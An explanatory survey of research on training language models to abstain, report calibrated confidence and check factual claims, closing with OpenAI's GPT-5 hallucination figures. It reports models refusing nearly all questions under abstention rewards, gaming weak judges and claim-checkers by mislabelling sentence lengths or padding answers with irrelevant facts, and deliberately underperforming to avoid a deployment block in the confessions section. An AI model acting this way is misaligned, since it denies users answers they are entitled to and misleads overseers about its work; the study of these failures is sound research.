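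This correction matters because even a small fixed reward for refusing can make a model refuse almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without first showing it examples of good searches, a fixed refusal reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the questions. Without that reward it answered 49.3% correctly, so answering would have earned it far more than refusing did. They attribute the refusals to laziness, since refusing takes one step and searching takes several. The first condition in Che and colleagues' theory, that answering earns less than refusing on average, could explain the result only if the model was right less than 5% of the time at the start. With AWA-RL and γ = 0.2, the model refused 24.6% of the questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

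After fine-tuning on 5,000 example searches, fixed refusal rewards no longer caused collapse, and AWA-RL's advantage shrank. The table compares AWA-RL with no refusal reward and with two fixed ones.

| Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.6 | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 55.0 | 29.7 |
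| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 58.5 | 25.0 |

Zhang and colleagues rank the methods by F-score, which Inspect Evals also reports for SimpleQA. AWA-RL has the highest F-score, 2.9 points above training with no refusal reward. A fixed refusal reward of 0.6 gets a higher net score, although AWA-RL matches it when γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way could refuse more questions about minority cultures or in languages with little training text, because it knows less about them.

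Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model would always answer and state its confidence, and the developer would withhold low-confidence answers.

### The size of the tested models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL have results only at 7 or 8 billion. The largest model trained to abstain in the six papers is Llama-3.3-70B, which Wei and colleagues trained with the ternary reward. Averaged over their four tests, its error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and its accuracy stayed at about 51%. GPT-5, which they tested but did not train, had an error rate of 28.3% and an accuracy of 65.1%, so it still had the higher net score.

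The benefit shrank as the models grew. On CRAG with documents, ternary training raised net score by 31.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, so they had fewer to remove. None of the six papers trains a frontier model this way, so they cannot show how much such a model would benefit or whether it would collapse.

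Size alone may not protect a frontier model from collapse. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the more than 36 models on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard had a negative net score, so training on questions that hard would meet their first condition for collapse. Easier questions would avoid that condition but bring back the opposite problem, too little abstention. When Gao and colleagues used KARL to train Llama-3.1-8B only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% of them wrongly.

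## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

A developer can avoid abstention collapse, in which a model learns to decline nearly everything, by removing the option to decline. The model answers every question and states how confident it is, and the developer or user decides which answers to accept. With the same model, a medical service might hide every answer below 90% confidence and a trivia app only those below 30%. This works only if the model is right about nine times in ten when it states 90%. Training therefore needs a reward that is highest when the stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

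### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q. Its average Brier score is:

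p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. Any other stated confidence gives a worse average score, which is why statisticians call this scoring rule proper. The table shows the scores of a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
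|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Even an accurate report has an expected Brier score of 0.24 here, because the p(1 − p) term remains, where p is the model's chance of being right. That term is zero only if the model is always right or always wrong, so using the Brier score alone as a reward is risky.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

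*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between those points and the model's stated confidence. A model that states 0.6 earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average. In general, a model that accurately reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

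The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model in two runs. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs to read, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

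To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence in each band and the share of its answers that were right. A calibration error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. They also tested each model on five or six question sets unlike its training data, including SimpleQA.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
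|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

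On familiar tasks, adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unseen tasks, training for correctness alone left the models worse calibrated than the base model. Adding the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error, but it was still more than 20 points, which Damani and colleagues concede is often high in absolute terms. When they sampled several answers to one unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in contradictory answers still tended to add up to more than 100%.

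Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

However, a model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only a little better. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A strict confidence threshold would therefore hide many right answers along with the wrong ones.

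### Why correctness needs the larger weight

Damani and colleagues gave correctness and the Brier score equal weight. Che and colleagues analysed the effect of varying the weight on correctness, α, while keeping the Brier score's weight at 1. If the model reports its confidence accurately, its average reward changes with p, its probability of answering correctly, at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. When this rate is negative, the model gets a higher average reward by becoming less accurate.

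With α = 0, the rate is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an average Brier score of 0.21, but it could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Training would then make the model worse on hard questions. Damani and colleagues warn of the same danger in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, especially with larger models. With α = 0.5, the problem remains for questions where p is below 25%.

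At α = 1 the rate is never negative, but it is zero at p = 0. Training therefore does not push a model to improve on a type of question that it always gets wrong, if it reports this accurately. The rate is also small when p is close to zero. At p = 1% it is 0.02, compared with 1.02 if α is 2. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a correctness weight above 1, which makes the rate positive everywhere. Equal weights did little visible harm in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, but their trained models were right on most of the familiar questions.

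The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score and is weighted equally with correctness, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average for reporting its confidence accurately. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes this incentive completely.

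Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made it abstain on everything. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. On questions the model could mostly answer, the share with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version reached 98%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they did not test whether the confidence the model writes would improve similarly. Their rule that α must exceed 1 comes from algebra.

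### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A developer could instead state the threshold t in the prompt and train the model to answer or abstain accordingly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Each problem came with a random threshold between 0 and 1, which set the penalty for a wrong answer.

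The attempt failed. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where abstaining can never help. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. A stated confidence of 0.6 means the model would answer at every threshold below 0.6 and abstain at every threshold above it. If all thresholds are equally likely, and the rewards are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the average reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used the same reward.

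After training with this reward, the small model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted for its confidence, did so 71% of the time. GPT-5 solved more of the problems, 68% compared with 39.5% for the small model.

The calibration training used only mathematics, and the skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe this as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they report errors of 0.31 for Grok 4 and 0.10 for GPT-5. The small model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still badly overconfident.

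In October 2026, another team with members at ByteDance reported success with thresholds in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the same division removed the effect of the penalty's size. If four of eight attempts abstain and four are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 whether t is 0.5 or 0.9. The threshold affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

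He and colleagues subtract the group's average but skip the division, so the same wrong answers get −0.5 at t = 0.5 and −4.5 at t = 0.9. The penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, and questions with high thresholds dominate the training. To counter this, they multiply every reward by (1 − t)^b. This does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, but a larger b shrinks the rewards at high thresholds. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to tell thresholds apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to tell them apart. Raising b steadily from 0 to 1 during training gave the best accuracy when the model had to answer.

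They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and HotpotQA questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to respond to the threshold, although Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that one model could not do this for every level of risk. But its 81% accuracy was still below the 90% required at the highest threshold.

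He and colleagues also trained models with the reward of Damani and colleagues, then applied the threshold t to the model's stated confidence outside the model. They compared this with having the model follow the threshold itself, using a score averaged over ten thresholds, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Stating a confidence scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 to 0.214), but following the threshold scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 to 0.236). Following the threshold also allows finer control, since the model that stated its confidence used only steps of 0.1.

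Neither method worked well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow thresholds scored −0.132, better than the −0.311 of the model that stated its confidence but worse than the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. Its reported shortfall from the thresholds implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, hardly more than the 8.3% it got right when it had to answer everything. It abstained more often but was poor at choosing which questions to skip. Users most need a warning on questions like these, but He and colleagues suggest that the errors come from missing knowledge, which leaves few right answers for a threshold to separate from wrong ones.

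### Confidence within an answer, and its readers

When only some steps of an answer are sound, a single confidence score can't show which ones. Wu and colleagues also trained their model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps. They had no labels for individual steps, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored it against whether the final answer was correct.

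Multiplying the confidences hides overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution, even though 80% is too high for its faulty steps. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step low confidence to rate the whole solution as doubtful. A model trained this way ranked correct steps above incorrect ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% before training.

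All these experiments compare confidence with answer keys and use a program to apply the threshold, so they do not test whether people interpret the confidence figures correctly. Someone who sees "60% confident" may not expect four in ten such answers to be wrong, and a highlighted step may make the other steps look more reliable than they are. The experiments therefore do not yet show that good calibration will lead users to believe fewer false answers.

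### Confessions

OpenAI has tried self-reports that use words instead of a number. After answering, the model writes a second text, a "confession", which states what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did so, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer.

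A model could in principle learn to fool the confession judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. If the judge accepts a false claim of success half the time, an honest admission earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

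They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that counted words badly. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge got worse at catching failures in the answers as training went on. But the judge's assessments of the confessions kept improving and became almost perfectly accurate.

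In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues used tests that differed from the training tasks to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was significantly more likely to report that the misbehaviour had made its answer fail, rather than that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. They give no percentages in their text. When the model had behaved well, training changed little because the untrained model already made few false confessions.

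Results on one test, of deliberately poor performance, appeared to get worse. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to avoid a condition that would block its deployment.

The overall result combines hallucination with other faults, such as exploiting a flawed grader or ignoring instructions, so it does not measure how much more often the model admits to inventing facts. Barak and colleagues also report that the model is less likely to confess honestly when it fails because of confusion than when it fails intentionally. A model may therefore admit to making up a birthday if it can detect that it guessed, but a model that learned the wrong date has no guess to report.

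## Can a training reward check the claims in a long answer?

Ternary and confidence rewards require knowing whether an answer is right, which is easy when a question has an answer key. A request such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" has no key because many different biographies would be correct. To reward true biographies and explanations, a developer has to check the claims in each one against evidence during training.

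There is good reason to try using a training reward to check the claims in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, and found that web pages supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's.

### From an answer to a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a procedure that has six steps:

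1. The model writes four answers to a prompt, each after a chain of thought.
2. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, splits each final answer into separate verifiable claims. It ignores the chain of thought.
3. A program runs a Google search for each claim.
4. The larger model reads the results and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.
5. A formula turns the marks into one reward for the answer.
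6. A variant of GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The formula in step 5 largely determines what the model learns. Suppose a model writes a scientist's biography with ten claims, and the evidence supports eight of them. The reward is 0.8 if it is the share of claims that are supported, 8 if it is the number of supported claims, and 0 if it is all-or-nothing. The table shows how each reward changes if the model rewrites the biography.

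| Version of the biography | Supported claims | Ratio | Count | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| Two false claims removed | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1 |
| One safe claim only | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten vague claims, such as "she published research" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 |
| Original plus ten true claims about her university | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 0 |
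| Original plus ten guesses, half of them right | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 13 | 0 |

A reader would want the two false claims removed. The ratio and the all-or-nothing reward give full marks to the biography without them, but also to a single safe sentence. The count gives no credit for removing errors and rewards guessing. Vague claims do well under all three rewards, and padding the biography with facts about something else raises both the ratio and the count.

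The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers in a less obvious way, because each further claim is another chance to lose the whole reward.

### Checking the chain of thought

Some researchers check the claims a model makes while reasoning, instead of those in its final answer. Li and Ng trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. A small verification model compared each sentence of the reasoning with the passages and scored it 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 if they did neither, as for a sentence like "Wait". Li and Ng added the average score to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct answer with five supported sentences, three neutral ones and two contradicted ones earned 1 + (5 − 2)/10 = 1.3.

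Li and Ng also changed GRPO, which normally reinforces or discourages every sentence of an answer alike. Their method makes contradicted sentences less likely and supported sentences more likely, whether the answer as a whole scored above or below average.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the comparison is with the base model. Li and Ng also report that their method beat plain GRPO on one hallucination test and one mathematics test, which is better evidence for the sentence checks. They did not measure false claims or correct detail in long answers. The model's mathematics scores fell when the training mix included 8,000 factual questions.

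*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a similar sentence-level reward for small reasoning models. The paper reports that this reward raised answer accuracy by 7.29% on average and outperformed Li and Ng's method. Answer accuracy does not measure how many false claims a long response contains.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025, *KnowRL*) split the whole chain of thought into small factual claims and rewarded the share that a knowledge base supported. They also gave 1 point for the required format and −1 for a wrong one. The final answer earned 2 points if correct, 1 if the model declined to answer and −1 if wrong. They tested several combinations of these rewards on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese equivalent.

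| Reward used in training | Wrong on SimpleQA | Declined on SimpleQA | Wrong on Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and claim check | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% |

The claim check did not reduce errors by itself. Adding it to the other two rewards led to 9 fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but 52 more on the Chinese test. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the model for declining. Before this training, the model answered 78.0% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and 1.7% correctly. With all three rewards, it still answered 1.7% correctly. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, although a second model trained the same way improved from 37.4% to 42.4%.

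Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested the model that Ren and colleagues released. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the published score, which counts only the questions a model attempts, rose as reported, from about 2% to about 6%. But the trained model declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

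### Checking the finished answer

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to block the shortcuts by combining three terms. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, its reward is:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is the ratio with 1 added to the denominator, so a single safe claim scores only 0.5, while the original biography, with 8 of 10 claims correct, scores 0.73. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Without the third term, the model learned to change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

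They tested different weights for the extra terms on six sets of prompts. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Ratio only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
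| Ratio and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Ratio and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for ratio and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the least popular answers. The researchers found that the model had raised its score by making general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term to the ratio reduced accuracy only slightly and made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's. The trained model made about half as many unsupported claims and 23% more supported ones.

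The relevance term can deter a small amount of padding but not a large amount. In the biography example, adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the first term from 0.73 to 0.81, a gain smaller than the 0.1 the model could lose for irrelevance. Adding ten raises it to 0.86, a gain of more than 0.1.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The researchers used the same claim-checking method, VeriScore, for training and testing, though they ran it with different models. They also measured general ability only through the GPT-4o comparison, so it is unclear whether the model got worse at mathematics or coding.

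### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team based mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simpler reward. A checking model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The answer earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the pages and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer.

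They trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with this reward and with two alternatives, the share of claims that were supported and a judge model's rating of overall quality. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, one of the ten general tests in the last column, uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests with a reference model's answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten general tests |
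|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Ratio of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed about 16 false claims per biography and almost no true ones, which is what a claim-checking reward is meant to achieve. However, 45.8% of its claims were still false, down from 76.2%.

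The ratio reward lowered AlpacaEval scores more than the all-or-nothing reward did, and the model trained with it tended to write more superficial, general descriptions. This fits what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they used the ratio without a relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention a relevance term in their version, so their comparison does not show that all-or-nothing rewards beat the full Meta formula, which includes one.

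The anchor to the model's starting behaviour, not the all-or-nothing reward, prevents very short answers. When the researchers weakened the anchor, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. They also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any general test, which partly explains why the averages stayed stable.

The model learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, it declined 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When told to answer everything, it did as well as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

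### Rerunning the methods on one model

Each team chose its own models, questions and graders, so their published gains are hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five methods for improving factuality, including KnowRL and the Meta method, and gave every version the same tests. The table shows three of the five. FAITH, a reward for short answers, also depends on whether the model seems to know the fact.

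| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Average supported share | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| Meta method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because its biographies average three words. Amatya and colleagues found no substantial gain from any of the five methods, but they did not test the all-or-nothing reward.

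This is weak evidence that the Meta method fails, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained only a small add-on to the model. But the short run cannot explain the whole difference, because the results already differed before reinforcement learning. At that stage, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own most accurate answers, which raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. The rerun used the same fine-tuning data, but the share rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Training only the add-on may have limited the gain, and the two teams also used different sets of biographies.

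The rerun did confirm that the Meta reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. In one run without the relevance term, the model said it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the formula, close to the maximum. However, irrelevant claims were about as common in the original model's answers, so the short run did not clearly teach the model to pad its answers.

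### Mistakes by the checker

A reward based on claim checks depends on the checker's accuracy. In the rerun, two authors labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's marks. On the claims where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. About a third of the rejected claims were therefore supported, and training on these marks would teach a model to leave out some true statements. The sample is small, and the two authors agreed on only 78% of the claims.

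Splitting an answer into claims is also unreliable. Two runs of the tool on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The tool also counted near-duplicates separately, so "was a community leader" and "was an activist" could each earn credit.

Training makes a checker's mistakes worse, because the model learns whatever the checker wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this on medical and science questions, using a model to check answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority view of a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini set the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Using GPT-OSS-120B reduced the problem but did not remove it. Checking a list of criteria differs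 from checking facts, but the result is relevant here because Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their claim checks.

### The cost of each training step

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but the original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes to check one long answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so checking all 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about 22 days. They ran the searches and checks in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. The checking alone required 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as they used to train the model. They cite an earlier estimate that human checkers would cost about $4 per answer, which comes to $64,000 for the same training run.

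Chen, Asai and colleagues collected web pages for each prompt before training and checked the whole answer in one pass, which processed two to four times as many answers in the same time as checking claim by claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also does much of the checking before training. Its method samples the original model several times, keeps the claims that outside evidence supports, and uses them as a checklist. The checklist favours facts the model can already state reliably, so it should not encourage the model to attempt facts it does not know.

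### Facts that no source covers

When a search finds nothing about a claim, the checker cannot tell whether the claim is true. VeriScore marks it as unsupported, just as it would a false claim, so a model trained on VeriScore loses reward for true but poorly documented facts. The all-or-nothing reward penalises only contradictions, so an answer with an invented detail about an obscure person can still receive full reward if no page mentions that detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues also dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages, so their model had little training on subjects where invented claims are hardest to detect.

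The choice of sources affects the results even for well-documented people. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote full-length answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The ranking also changed, and the Meta method moved from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

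A reward could check whether a model's reasoning steps agree with each other, which would not require sources. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) proposes such a reward and criticises earlier methods for depending on outside knowledge. The reward could catch a model that contradicts a fact it has learned, but it would miss a wrong birthday that the model had learned and repeated at every step, because the steps would still be consistent.

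## What did OpenAI report for GPT-5, and how did it measure it?

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models, which often gave fewer correct answers after training as well as fewer wrong ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and reported that it made far fewer false statements with little loss of correct detail.

GPT-5 is a group of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with the model it replaced, GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, and gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. The largest reductions in hallucination come from the comparison with o3, and their size depends on how often o3 was wrong.

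### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI writes that reducing factual hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many applications that other companies build on the models do not. OpenAI therefore trained the models both to browse effectively and to make fewer false statements when they rely on memory.

The GPT-5 system card does not explain how OpenAI trained the models to hallucinate less. It describes no reward for factual answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI penalised wrong answers, checked claims one by one, rewarded accurate confidence or did something else. OpenAI gave more detail about its work on other faults, such as sycophancy, which it tried to reduce by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) adds only that the company trained GPT-5 to be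 "more self-aware of its own limitations". The GPT-5 results therefore do not show which training method works best in a frontier model.

OpenAI did describe one reward for honesty. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. It chose three settings in which earlier reasoning models had often misled users:

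- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access or far too much work.
- Tasks that needed a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or made to return error codes.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed something important, such as the image that a question was about.

Song and colleagues had trained small models in a similar way, making 10% of their mathematics problems unanswerable. This kind of reward is easier to design than one for factual recall, because a developer who has disabled the browser knows that the model should admit failure. If the question is a minor politician's birthday, the right response depends on whether the model has learned the date, which the developer does not know in advance. OpenAI does not report how large the reward was, what share of the training tasks was impossible, or how often the trained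 model gave up on tasks it could have done.

### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

For its main test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A grading model, which could also browse, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The table gives OpenAI's results, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others on the assumption that the error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the total number of correct and wrong claims.

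| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The share of wrong claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. Shorter answers explain little of this. An average response from gpt-5-thinking contained about 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones than one from o3. If OpenAI had just shortened o3's answers, cutting 0.8 wrong claims would also have cut about five correct ones. Gpt-5-thinking also did much better than GPT-4o, which had about the same error rates as o3 on these prompts.

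The gain was smaller for gpt-5-main, which answers most questions in ChatGPT. Its share of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of responses with a major error was 44% lower. Its average response had about 0.9 fewer correct claims and 0.4 fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o's, so part of this improvement came from making fewer claims.

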